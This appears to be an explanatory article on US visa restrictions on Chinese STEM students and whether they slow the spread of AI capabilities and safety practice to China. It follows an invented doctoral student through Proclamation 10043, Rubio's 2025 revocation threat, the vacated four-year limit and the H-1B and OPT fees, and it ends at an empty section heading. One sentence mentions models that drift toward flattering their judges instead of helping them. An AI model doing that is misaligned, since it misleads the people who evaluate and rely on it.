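# US visa restrictions on Chinese STEM students: slowing Chinese AI and spreading safety methods

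## What do the visa rules have to do with AI safety?

Since 2020 the United States has made it harder for Chinese students and researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to enter, stay and work in the country. *Proclamation 10043* (2020), an order by President Donald Trump, bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers because of their ties to certain Chinese institutions. More visa measures followed in 2025, after Trump returned to office. His administration also imposed a $100,000 fee on employers for some new work visas, but a court has since struck down the fee. The administration has also proposed charging universities similar sums when their foreign graduates take jobs.

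In 2020, the White House presented the proclamation as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal American technology. The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) instead justifies its proposal to charge universities as a way to combat fraud and protect American workers.

Visa rules bear indirectly on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, by affecting who trains in the United States. A Chinese researcher who trains there and then goes home may bring back knowledge of how to make AI systems more powerful, how to make them safe, or both. Either kind of knowledge could help China's AI developers. The safety knowledge could also benefit people in other countries, who may use Chinese models or be harmed by their misuse.

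Many people could carry such knowledge. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that students from China earned 17% of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020, or between five and six thousand degrees. According to the same study, about 87% of Chinese doctoral graduates had stayed in the United States. Both figures are from before most of the rules discussed here.

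### One student's path

Ning, an invented student, has just finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in Beijing. A university in California has offered her a doctoral place in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules.

Ning needs an F-1 visa, the US student visa, to take up the place. If she were going as a visiting researcher, she would probably have applied for a J-1, the visa for exchange visitors. US law reserves the F category for people who have a home abroad and who come temporarily and solely to study, as the Department of Homeland Security stresses in its fee proposal. She therefore needs further permission for anything she might want to do in the US after graduation.

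The proclamation can stop Ning at this first step. It covers Chinese nationals who want an F or J visa for graduate study or research and who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development. Whether it applies to Ning therefore depends largely on which Beijing university she attended. It exempts undergraduates, so it would not have applied to her if she had come to America at eighteen for a bachelor's degree. She could also lose her visa after getting it. TIME reports that around 1,000 Chinese scholars had their visas revoked as a result of the proclamation.

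Suppose Ning gets in and her doctorate takes six years. Under the long-standing rule known as duration of status, a student may stay as long as the course lasts. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that would have limited most F and J visa holders to four years unless they applied for more time. Universities objected that most doctorates take much longer than that, an argument set out in the American Council on Education's *Federal Court Blocks DHS Rule Ending Duration of Status for International Students* (2026). Ning would have had to apply in the middle of her research, to an agency that already had a backlog. She won't have to, at least for now, because a federal judge threw the rule out before it took effect. Rahman (2026), in *Judge Strikes Down Trump's New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, reported in November that the judge found it arbitrary and beyond the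 authority Congress gave the department.

Ning's reason for holding a student visa ends with the doctorate. The usual next step is Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets F-1 graduates work in their field for a year. According to Brooklyn College's *STEM Extension Optional Practical Training (OPT) for F-1 Students*, graduates in STEM subjects can add 24 months, for a total of three years, if their employer uses E-Verify, the federal system for checking that a worker may legally take a job. OPT has no annual quota, so Ning does not have to compete for a place. *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, cites government records showing that 64% of F-1 graduates in STEM subjects use OPT, and 67% of those with doctorates.

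Under the proposed fee, Ning's university would owe $70,000 when it recommended her for OPT and another $30,000 for the STEM extension. Her first job at an American AI company would then depend partly on her university's budget, or on her own savings if the university passed the fee on to her. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of institutions told the government they could not afford the fee. In mid-November 2026 the fee was still a proposal, so Ning's university would have owed nothing.

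To stay longer than OPT allows, Ning needs an employer to sponsor her for an H-1B, a temporary US work visa for specialised jobs. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, explains the rules in *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025). H-1B status lasts up to three years, and the employer can renew it for three more. The law generally limits new H-1B workers to 65,000 a year, plus up to 20,000 more who have a master's degree or higher from an American university. Employers ask for more places than that, so the government holds a lottery. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the limit, so Ning has to enter the lottery if she goes to a company but not if she becomes a professor. Her three years of OPT matter partly because they give a company several chances to get a place for her.

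A company with an H-1B place for Ning might also have to pay the $100,000 fee that Trump announced in September 2025. Earlier that year, the ordinary charges for a first petition ran from $960 to $7,380. National Law Review's *USCIS Clarifies $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025) reports that official guidance from October 2025 exempted graduates who change from F-1 to H-1B inside the United States. The fee applied mainly to people abroad, though Boston University's *USCIS Publishes Additional Guidance Regarding $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025) notes that it could also apply to someone inside the country if the government refused the change of status. Under those terms, Ning could go straight from OPT to an H-1B without the fee. If she went home to Beijing first, an American company that wanted to hire her back would have to pay it, which would make it harder for her to return.

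The $100,000 H-1B visa fee applied to new petitions filed after September 21, 2025, and remained in force for more than eight months. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reported that a federal judge struck it down in June 2026 as a tax Congress had never authorised, and that an appeals court declined to suspend that decision in July. Trump renewed the fee in September while the court order still stood, according to Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

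If Ning uses every year open to her, she will spend six years on her doctorate, three on OPT and six on an H-1B. She will have had temporary status for fifteen years, from her early twenties to her late thirties. An employer can sponsor her for permanent residence during that time, and a pending application can extend the H-1B past its sixth year. Until she becomes a permanent resident, her right to remain depends on a university or an employer.

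She may also leave because she wants to. Chinese institutions have offered returning scientists well-funded laboratories, prestige and high pay. Xie and colleagues found that returns from the United States were rising steadily before 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of about 150 academic scientists. Returns then rose faster in most fields. One scientist who left was Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and went on to head the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. A widely read article on Chinese social media thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending him back, which is weak evidence about his own motives. But his case shows that a senior AI researcher can return for reasons that have little to do with a visa.

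### What a returning researcher carries

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, safely or not. Finding a security hole in a bank's software is a capability, and a model has it whether the bank's engineer or a thief is asking.

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. In one common method, people mark which of two answers from a model they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. A developer can use this to teach a model to refuse the thief while still helping the engineer.

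Safety practice is a wider term for what a developer does to find and reduce dangers. It includes using alignment methods, testing for dangerous capabilities, deciding whether to release a system, and monitoring it in use. For example, a company might ask biologists to check whether a new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, and delay release until the company has addressed any problems they find.

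Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working with others and that it is hard to convey in a paper. A published article can explain how to train a model on human preferences, but it is much harder to write down how an experienced colleague notices, after reading a few dozen answers, that the model's answers have begun to flatter its judges instead of helping them. Ning would learn that by working next to the colleague for a year.

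Now suppose she spends her OPT years at an American AI company and then takes a job with a developer in Beijing. She may know how to keep a huge training run from failing halfway, which would help her new employer build a stronger system sooner. She may also be in the habit of testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and have a sense of which test results to distrust. Refusing her a visa at the start would have kept both kinds of expertise from reaching Beijing through her. The supposed trade-off is that visa rules that slow the spread of capability skills may also slow the spread of safety practice, because the same people carry both.

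The argument holds only if several things are true at once. Ning must have learned some safety practice in America, and a doctorate in, say, image recognition might include none. That practice must also be something her new employer could not easily get from published papers or work out alone. Finally, the employer has to use it, because even a well-trained safety specialist doesn't make anything safer if managers ignore the test results. Capability skills need a willing employer too, but a company has an obvious commercial reason to want them.

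The two kinds of knowledge also overlap. Training a model on human preferences makes it less likely to do what its developer does not want, and also makes it more pleasant and useful, so more people will pay for it. Someone who takes that technique home brings both an alignment method and a commercial advantage, and visa rules cannot restrict one without restricting the other.

### Three different outcomes

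The visa rules can lead to three outcomes that matter for AI: a Chinese student is kept out of the US, comes and stays, or comes and later goes home.

The United States can keep Ning out, in which case she does her doctorate in China or a third country and learns whatever she learns about capabilities or safety there. It can admit her and keep her, in which case she works for an American university or company, and Chinese developers get her knowledge only through what she publishes or discusses with colleagues. Or it can admit her and let her return to China with her American training. Only this last outcome sends both the capabilities knowledge and the safety knowledge in the supposed trade-off to China with her.

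The rules on Ning's path have different effects. The proclamation applies only to Chinese nationals and mostly at the start of the path, so it mainly keeps people out. The OPT and H-1B fees apply to every nationality, after an American university has trained the student. If both were in force, it would be harder for the US to keep people like Ning, and some of those who had to leave would take what they had learned back to China. The fees could also deter applicants who would not come for the degree without some prospect of a job afterwards. The four-year limit might have sent some students home before they finished their doctorates.

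An official who wants to deny China skilled AI researchers could therefore consistently support the proclamation and oppose both fees. Someone who hopes that returning researchers will spread safety practice would find the fees harder to judge, because they might send more trained people back to China now but leave fewer to train later.

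## Whom does Proclamation 10043 keep out?

Trump signed *Proclamation 10043*, the first obstacle Ning faces, on May 29, 2020, and it took effect three days later. He used a power Congress gave the president to suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he finds detrimental to the United States (Congressional Research Service, *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*, 2026).

### What the text covers

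For Chinese graduate students and researchers seeking F or J visas, the ban depends on whether they have a link to a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion. The link can be study, work, funding, or research done at the entity or on its behalf. Past jobs, degrees and research projects count as much as current ones, and the text sets no time limit, so a 1995 bachelor's degree from such an entity is still a link. The funding clause is in the present tense, but the University of Massachusetts (2020), in legal guidance for its campuses, reads it as covering past funding too.

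The proclamation defines military-civil fusion as actions by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technologies and divert them to military use. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that other parts of the US government define it differently. The Defense Department's definition, for example, includes shared infrastructure and logistics and does not mention taking technology from abroad. Chinese writers also use the term loosely, and have cited the Bayh-Dole Act, a 1980 US law on commercialising university research, as an American example. The proclamation does not define "implements" or "supports", so it might cover a university that runs a secret weapons laboratory or, on a loose reading, one that contributes very little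 to military-civil fusion.

Permanent residents are exempt, as are the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, members of the US armed forces and their immediate families, and people whom the United States must admit under international agreements. Officials can also admit someone for law enforcement reasons or in the national interest. The exemption that matters for most students covers fields that the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security decide would not contribute to military-civil fusion. The ban does not apply to other visas, so a researcher barred from entering on a J-1 could still come on an H-1B if an employer sponsored her.

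The proclamation can also affect students already in America, because it requires the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of those who meet the same test. A visa is permission to travel to the border and ask to enter, so losing one does not by itself end a student's stay. According to Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration firm that opposes the proclamation, the student keeps her legal status but would need a new visa to return if she left. The government may also try to deport her because of the revocation.

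Going home can be risky even for a student whose visa has not been revoked. *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students could be hurting*, a CNN report (Hollingsworth, Xiong and Culver, 2021), describes Dennis Hu, a fourth-year doctoral student in computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. He flew to China for the Lunar New Year in early 2020, before the proclamation existed, planning to renew his visa and come back. A year and a half later he was still in China.

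### The stated reasons

Trump's complaint about stolen technology centred on students and researchers with past or present ties to the People's Liberation Army, China's military, whom he described as at high risk of exploitation. The White House fact sheet added that China pursues military-civil fusion by coercion as well as co-option. On this account, even a student who comes only to learn can be dangerous, because an official in China may later demand what she learned.

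Trump's reasons concern people associated with the army, but the rule covers anyone from an institution that supports a much wider policy, including people who have never had anything to do with the army. In a 2020 statement reported by the defence publication Janes, the State Department described a different test, saying the ban applied where a person's own academic or research activities were likely to support such an institution. The proclamation does not require officials to find that.

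### At the visa window

Consular officers, the State Department officials who interview visa applicants abroad, have to apply these rules to each applicant. The department has published neither the list of entities it counts nor the list of fields it exempts, so applicants have to guess whether the rules bar them. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought the department was unlikely to publish these lists, because the Chinese government could use precise criteria to evade the rules.

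The universities most likely to be covered are the Seven Sons of National Defence, which China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises and which send many graduates to defence companies and the military. One of them is Beihang University in Beijing. Zwetsloot and colleagues arrived at a list of eleven universities by adding four others from the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to organisations that the government considers a security or foreign policy risk. Some American universities also impose their own restrictions. The University of Maryland, for example, states in *Restricted Entities Lists* that it does not enrol students from the Seven Sons.

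A student's employer or scholarship can also lead to a visa refusal. Some students funded by the China Scholarship Council, a government body that pays for study abroad, have reported refusals. In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu, both major AI developers, to its list of "Chinese military companies". Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026) warns that ties to a listed company may lead to a refusal. This is a lawyer's inference, as the government keeps the list under a different law, and Alibaba has sued to be removed from it. Still, the warning is sensible for a student who has spent a summer working on Alibaba's language models.

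There is less doubt about which fields the proclamation covers. A State Department fact sheet lists AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and several others. Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed, with little confidence, that the ban reaches every STEM field, because Chinese plans for military-civil fusion mention so many technologies.

If the officer cannot decide, the application goes into "administrative processing". The officer formally refuses it while other agencies check the applicant, but may issue the visa later. One such security check is older than the proclamation, and Chodorow Law Offices reports that waits for it have at times exceeded a year and that one client waited eight years. The delay alone can make a student lose her university place.

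She has little chance of a successful appeal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has no uniform appeals process for refusals, and American courts generally will not review a consular officer's decision about someone abroad. They make an exception if the refusal burdens an American citizen's constitutional rights, but even then the government only has to show a genuine reason that is legitimate on its face. Someone stuck in administrative processing is in a slightly better position, since most courts that have considered the question let applicants sue over unreasonable delay. But winning such a case only forces the officer to make a decision, and the officer may still refuse the visa.

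### Three applicants

Suppose Ning's degree is from Beihang. She wants to do a doctorate, so the undergraduate exemption does not help her. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons and has been on the Entity List since 2001, and the ban covers her subject. An officer will almost certainly refuse her, even if she spent her time at Beihang writing programs that read medical scans. Wanting to work in California on making AI models safer would not help her, because the proclamation has no exemption for safety research. Her best hope would be for an official to decide that admitting her was in the national interest. Huxiu's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports such refusals since the proclamation for applicants from Beihang, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

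If her degree is from Peking University, it is much less clear whether the proclamation bars her. Peking is not one of the eleven universities. But according to a State Department paper cited by Chodorow Law Offices, more than 150 Chinese universities, including Peking, have gained credentials for secret weapons research since 2009. An officer who treated those credentials as disqualifying could refuse her. She will probably get her visa, perhaps after months of checks, but she cannot find out in advance. A government scholarship or an internship at Baidu would make approval less likely.

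The third applicant, Ning's nineteen-year-old cousin, has finished a year at Beihang and wants to start again as an undergraduate in California. He is exempt and can study machine learning there, because the exemption depends on the course he is applying for, not on where he has studied. If he stays on for a master's degree four years later, he will be a graduate student who once studied at Beihang, and the proclamation could stop him from returning if he flies home for a holiday. Chodorow Law Offices considers it unclear whether the ban applies to people returning to the United States for OPT.

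### How many people it stops

More than 1,000 of the revocations mentioned earlier came in the first four months. For refusals, the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* lists how many visa applications officers found ineligible each year, by legal ground. The figures below are for temporary visas. Because the department's fiscal year ends in September, the first figure covers only four months of the proclamation, when the pandemic had closed many consulates to routine applicants.

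| Fiscal year | Applications found ineligible | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | Proclamation 10043 only | State Department |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Proclamation 10043 only | Chodorow Law Offices, from State Department figures |
| 2022 | 1,764 | All proclamations suspending entry | State Department |
| 2023 | 1,209 | All proclamations suspending entry | State Department |
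| 2024 | 1,102 | All proclamations suspending entry | State Department |

From 2022, the department no longer listed the proclamation separately. If it moved those cases into the general line for presidential proclamations, which covers every nationality, the last three figures are upper limits. Caixin Global's *The Impact of US Ban on Chinese Researchers on International Study Plans* (2021) cited a Chinese state media count of more than 500 refused graduate students in July 2021, about a quarter of the official total for that fiscal year.

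Few people get such a decision reversed. In 2024 applicants overcame 48 refusals under all these proclamations, against 1,102 new ones. By comparison, they overcame about 672,000 refusals on the ground that officers use for incomplete applications and administrative processing, against about 810,000 new ones. (Some of the reversals in both groups will have been of refusals from earlier years.)

The official counts also miss some people. A student whose application is still in administrative processing when term starts may be counted only among those 810,000. Others never apply, because they expect a refusal.

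Zwetsloot and colleagues tried to include the students who never apply. They found in the eleven universities' graduate employment reports that 8,779 of the 2019 graduates had gone abroad for further study. Some reports didn't name the destination country, so they filled the gaps with the average US share from those that did, and estimated that 2,847 had gone to the United States. They treated this as a minimum because it left out people who had worked for a few years first and people who might be disqualified because of an employer or a scholarship. They finally estimated that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who start STEM graduate courses in the United States.

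This range is a low-confidence estimate. Its lower end rests on data, but its upper end assumes more than 2,000 extra students a year whom no dataset records. The range matches what unnamed officials told the New York Times and Reuters in 2020. It also assumes that officers apply the ban mainly to the eleven universities, and would be much higher if they included Peking and Tsinghua. Officials preferred to compare the number with the roughly 370,000 Chinese students then in the United States, which makes it about 1%, but most of those students were never at risk from the ban.

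About three-quarters of the blocked students would have been master's students. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimate that around 820 new doctoral students came from these universities in 2018, so the ban affects advanced research training less than the headline estimate suggests. They could not make a similar estimate for visiting researchers on J-1 visas because nobody publishes data on where those researchers previously studied or worked. This gap matters because China specialists and university officials consider researchers a greater risk than students, on average.

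### Still in force

President Joe Biden kept the proclamation throughout his term. In August 2024 the University of Massachusetts was still telling its campuses to prepare new Chinese students for delays, and warning that border officers might turn away someone with a valid visa. In May 2025, after Trump returned to office, his administration added a separate policy on Chinese students in "critical fields". The proclamation lasts until a president terminates it. No president has done so, and Huxiu described it as a current restriction in late November 2026.

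### Judging people by their university

The main criticism of the proclamation is that it bars people for where they have studied rather than for anything they have done. The White House promised in 2020 that the proclamation would not affect students who came for legitimate reasons. Chodorow Law Offices calls that a misrepresentation, because an officer can refuse someone merely for having attended certain universities, without evidence that they have done or plan to do anything wrong. The firm wants the government to limit the ban to people coming for illicit purposes and to publish a list of the entities it knows are covered.

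The State Department has called the proclamation a "middle way" that protects an open university system from a few people who come under false pretences. The best defence of it is that a consular officer cannot identify those people but can see which university is on an application. A spy will lie in the interview, and even an honest student doesn't know whether someone will put pressure on her in five years' time. US law already let officers refuse anyone they had reason to believe was coming to break export laws, but the State Department told the Senate in 2018 that its powers to refuse risky Chinese students were inadequate.

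A lawyer at Chodorow Law Offices has seen security checks catch scientists who had used cover stories to hide their ties to the Chinese military. This is some evidence for both sides, since applicants do sometimes conceal such ties, as the government fears, but checks on individuals sometimes uncover them.

The defence also supports background tests in general better than it supports this one. Beihang is an elite university, and Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much its students think about military-civil fusion when they enrol. Some laboratories at universities outside the eleven do military work, and a ban based on those eleven could let in their researchers. If a Beihang degree makes someone too dangerous to admit as a doctoral student, it is also hard to see why she may work in an American company's laboratory on an H-1B.

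Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest judging applicants by their department or laboratory rather than their university. Ning's work on medical scans could then count in her favour, and a Peking graduate who had worked on weapons could not rely on the university's name. But officials would need detailed, up-to-date knowledge of thousands of Chinese laboratories.

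## What has changed for Chinese students since 2025?

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that his department would work with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, "including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or studying in critical fields". The State Department would also revise its criteria to scrutinize every future visa application from mainland China and Hong Kong more closely. The full statement, which the legal news website Mondaq reprinted, is two sentences long and gives consular officers no test to apply, unlike Proclamation 10043, which gives them a vague one.

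### What Rubio left undefined

The word "including" means that party connections and critical fields are only examples, so students with neither could also lose their visas. Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students* reports that a senior official confirmed the policy applied to all students from China, but Rubio did not specify this in either of the two statements he issued that day.

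A "connection" to the party might mean a student's own membership, a parent's job in a city government or a scholarship from a state body, and the number of students affected would vary greatly depending on which was meant. "Critical fields" was just as vague. Michigan Public (2025), a radio station, thought it probably meant subjects such as semiconductor engineering and aerospace. *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025) reported that the department's spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, declined to give examples at a briefing the next day but spoke of stopping China from taking American research to strengthen its military.

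AI would fit that description, and the State Department already counted it among the fields the proclamation covers. Still, a machine learning student could not be sure that the new policy put her at risk. Boston University's *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025) warned that the department had not explained how it would act, what counted as a critical field or which criteria officers would use.

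The policy could affect many more people than the proclamation does. Rubio made no exception for undergraduates, and he threatened students already in the country, who numbered about 277,000 by Ambrose's count. Even Ning's cousin, the undergraduate, could lose his visa in his first year for choosing machine learning.

### Trump welcomes Chinese students

Two weeks later Trump appeared to reverse much of this. On June 11 he posted an outline of a trade deal with China on his social network, Truth Social. The deal would let Chinese students continue to use American colleges and universities, which he wrote "has always been good with me!" The Los Angeles Times (2025) noted that he gave no details and that both governments still had to approve the deal. Zhao and Razdan of the South China Morning Post report that he went further in spoken remarks, pledging to help Chinese students stay in the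 United States after graduating.

Trump gave the figure of 600,000 on August 25, 2025, when American and Chinese officials were again negotiating over trade. He was speaking to reporters at the White House before a meeting with South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. Before giving the figure, he complained of hearing stories that the United States would shut Chinese students out and said, "We're going to allow their students to come in" (Fox News, 2025).

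If Trump meant 600,000 students at one time, he was proposing to more than double the number of Chinese students in the US. But he mentioned no period in the quoted remarks, so he may not have meant any increase. *Trump says the U.S. would accept 600,000 Chinese students* (Yam, 2025) reports that some outspoken Republicans believed he meant it and objected. The remarks were not an order to consular officers. The Office of the Federal Register catalogues the occasion as an exchange with reporters in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea* (2025).

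Both times, Trump was talking about students during a trade negotiation. The official who spoke to Axios in May had also linked the two, saying "everything is connected". Visas may be useful to bargain with, but using them this way weakens the security argument for revoking them, because a chip design student who is dangerous remains so after China makes a trade concession. Rubio's threat and Trump's welcome are consistent only if the administration considers most Chinese students harmless and means to remove a few, which is roughly what the proclamation already does.

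### Revocations and social media checks

It is hard to tell how far officials carried out Rubio's threat. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students*, an entry in a public log of immigration measures, records a directive that took effect on the day of the announcement, but has no count of the visas revoked under it. Fox News reported that 4,000 foreign students lost visas in the administration's first 100 days, nearly all of them with serious criminal records, but those cases came before Rubio's statement and were not limited to Chinese students.

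The government did change how it screens applicants. On May 27, 2025, the day before his announcement, Rubio ordered a halt to new student visa interviews. According to George Washington University's *Student Visa Policy Updates from the U.S. Department of State*, the pause would last until the department issued guidelines on wider social media screening, and students with appointments should keep them. Even a few weeks' delay in May or June was serious for a student due to start in August.

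Applicants had been giving the government their social media usernames since 2019 (Fortune, 2025), so the change was in how closely officers would read the accounts. Rubio's cable to embassies did not describe the new checks but suggested they would take more staff and time. In June the State Department restarted interviews and told student and exchange visa applicants of all nationalities to make their profiles public.

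These checks are better at finding political opinions than at finding people who might pass on research, since someone planning to do that is unlikely to post about it. They may turn up an undeclared employer or a photograph taken in a military laboratory, but they also give honest applicants a reason to worry about an old joke or an argument about Taiwan. Jonathan Friedman of PEN America, a free-expression group, told Fortune that the extra vetting would deter students from coming.

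### The four-year limit

On July 17, 2026, DHS published a much more detailed measure, a final rule to end duration of status. It applied to students of every nationality and was to take effect on September 15. DHS had first proposed the change during Trump's first term. The Biden administration withdrew that proposal, and DHS revived it in August 2025. The rule did single out Chinese journalists, who would have had 90 days at a time, while most others would have had 240, according to *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回*, a report on the Chinese news site 中国侨网.

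The table compares the existing system with the rule. It draws on *US Caps Length of Student Visas, Eliminates ‘Duration of Status’* (McKenzie and Taylor, 2026) and *Policy primer* (Milliken, 2026), both from the American Institute of Physics.

| | Duration of status (still in force) | The July 2026 rule (never took effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | As long as the course lasts | Length of the course, up to four years |
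| Who decides on extra time | Mainly the university | DHS, on application and for a fee |
| Graduate students changing programme or university | Allowed | Barred, with narrow exceptions |
| Another degree at the same or a lower level | Allowed | Barred |
| Time to leave after finishing (F-1) | 60 days | 30 days |
| Moving on to OPT | Permission to work | Permission to work and, from March 2027, an extension of stay |

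The four-year limit would have affected nearly every foreign doctoral student. McKenzie and Taylor cite an American Institute of Physics report that found about 97% of international students take more than four years to finish a PhD, with a median of six years.

If Ning had started her doctorate in autumn 2026 under this rule, her permission to stay would have run out in autumn 2030, around when DHS expected the largest rise in extension applications. DHS advised students to apply six months ahead, using the same form that tourists use to extend a visit. Filing it online cost $420 in 2026. Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean for international students* describes the extension as discretionary, so officials could have refused one to a student who was doing well.

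Ning could instead have left the country and applied for a new visa, but a consular officer would have reviewed her case again and could have decided that the proclamation covered her after all. If she had failed by either route, she would have gone home with four years of American training in machine learning and no degree. Sending her back at that point would have worked against the goal of keeping such training out of China.

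The limits on changing course also matter for what students learn. Under the rule, a graduate student could switch programme or university only if officials accepted extenuating circumstances, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A student who started in image recognition and became interested in AI safety might have had to stay where she was, even if the only suitable research group was at another university. If her supervisor had moved, she would have needed permission to follow.

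In its announcement, DHS argued that duration of status let people remain "indefinitely without routine government oversight" (quoted in Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said thousands of people had kept enrolling in courses to avoid going home. In its reply to public comments, DHS described the cap as a way to check on students' progress and denied that it wanted to make them finish in four years. It conceded that fewer foreigners might enrol, but said it could not estimate how many fewer because there was no precedent.

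The government had tried fixed stays before. Milliken recounts that from 1973 students had to renew their permission every year, until officials could no longer keep up with the paperwork and introduced duration of status in 1979. The government suspended it in 1981 out of concern that it could not keep track of students, the same concern that was behind the 2026 rule. It addressed that concern by requiring universities to report more about their students, and restored duration of status in 1983. Universities now send those reports through a federal database called SEVIS.

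### The lawsuit and the appeal

On August 18, 2026, eight education groups and unions sued DHS over the rule in federal court in Boston. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to answer public comments and give adequate reasons for their rules. Judge F. Dennis Saylor blocked the rule nationwide on September 14, the day before it was due to take effect.

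Saylor ruled on the whole case on November 16 and vacated, or cancelled, the rule. The government had told him that it was critical for national security, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule*. *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap* (Connolly and Rose, 2026) reports his objection that DHS had not explained how a discretionary review four years into a student's stay would help it catch fraud, or why the benefit would outweigh the "immense costs" of giving up the existing system. NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators and a plaintiff in the case, adds that he faulted the department for not properly considering whether it could use SEVIS to enforce the rules instead.

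DHS could try to fix those failures of reasoning in a new rule with better evidence. The limits on changing course would be harder to save. Saylor held that they exceeded the powers Congress had given the department, because they would "prevent or discourage the very activity" that student visas exist to allow.

The government has appealed only the temporary September order. It filed the appeal with the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit on September 30, and Alonso (2026), in *DHS Appeals Block on International Student Time Limits*, reported at the time that its lawyers wanted a fast decision. In November they asked the appeals court to wait for Saylor's final ruling, and on November 13 the court put the case on hold for 30 days. Three days later, Saylor's judgment replaced the September order, so NAFSA thinks the appeal may become moot, leaving the court with nothing to decide.

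To revive the rule, the government would have to challenge the November judgment. As of November 18, it was not yet known whether it would, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). The government normally has 60 days to appeal, so the deadline would be in mid-January 2027. Duration of status remains the law unless a higher court suspends or reverses Saylor's decision.

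### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to bar all Chinese students. In March 2025, two months before Rubio's announcement, House Republicans introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act, which would deny student visas to Chinese citizens regardless of their university, field or party connections. The bill has not become law. It conflicts with what Trump said in June and August 2025, and Milliken described Congress in August 2026 as deadlocked on immigration, so its prospects are poor for now.

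Ambrose reports that Congress passed a narrower restriction in 2024, which bars Chinese citizens from working at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories unless they get a waiver. As a senator, Rubio wanted such a ban at all 17 Department of Energy national laboratories, and Senator Tom Cotton and other Republicans have taken up the idea. If they succeed, some Chinese graduates of American universities will have fewer possible employers in the United States and one more reason to take their training elsewhere.

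### How an announcement can deter students

Rubio's statement was enough to worry some Chinese students when the policy had hardly begun. Fu, Leung and Wu (2025), in *Anxious Chinese students are scrambling*, interviewed students within a day of it. One at Johns Hopkins University, who had spent a third of his life in the United States, was thinking about leaving for the first time. In Hong Kong, an education consultancy was helping students who already held American offers to apply elsewhere too, mostly in Britain and Australia. These are only a few interviews from a tense week, and students who apply to a British university as a precaution may not go there.

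The same fear can keep people in the country. Zou Renge, a master's student in Chicago, had planned to work in humanitarian aid abroad after graduating, but decided to stay and look for a job in the United States. Her caution makes sense, since she could lose her visa and be unable to return. Such a threat could therefore reduce the number of new students and make some current ones less willing to travel.

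The day after the announcement, Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, said the city would welcome students who faced unfair treatment in the United States. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had already invited Harvard's international students to continue their studies there, after Trump tried to stop Harvard from enrolling them. Students who accept these offers still learn machine learning, but from different people. Zhang Qi, a postdoctoral researcher in Beijing, told Fu and colleagues that more talented people might now stay at Tsinghua, Peking University or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which would benefit Chinese science.

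A government that wants fewer Chinese students in sensitive subjects can make a vague threat without hiring more consular officers or writing a detailed rule that a judge could strike down. But the threat is poorly targeted. The proclamation turns away people with particular links, whereas talk of "critical fields" deters students who are cautious or have good offers elsewhere. It is less likely to deter someone whom a Chinese agency has sent to collect research.

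The four-year limit may also have deterred students, although it never applied to anyone. Alan Garber, Harvard's president, warned in July 2026 that shifting immigration policy could discourage people from wanting to study in the United States. Milliken ties much of the recent fall in international enrolment to uncertainty about changes the government has made or only attempted, including the H-1B fee, social media screening, detentions and travel bans. Students heard about all of these within about a year and a half, so it is very difficult to say how many stayed away because of Rubio's announcement.

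## How do H-1B fees and post-study work rules affect who stays?

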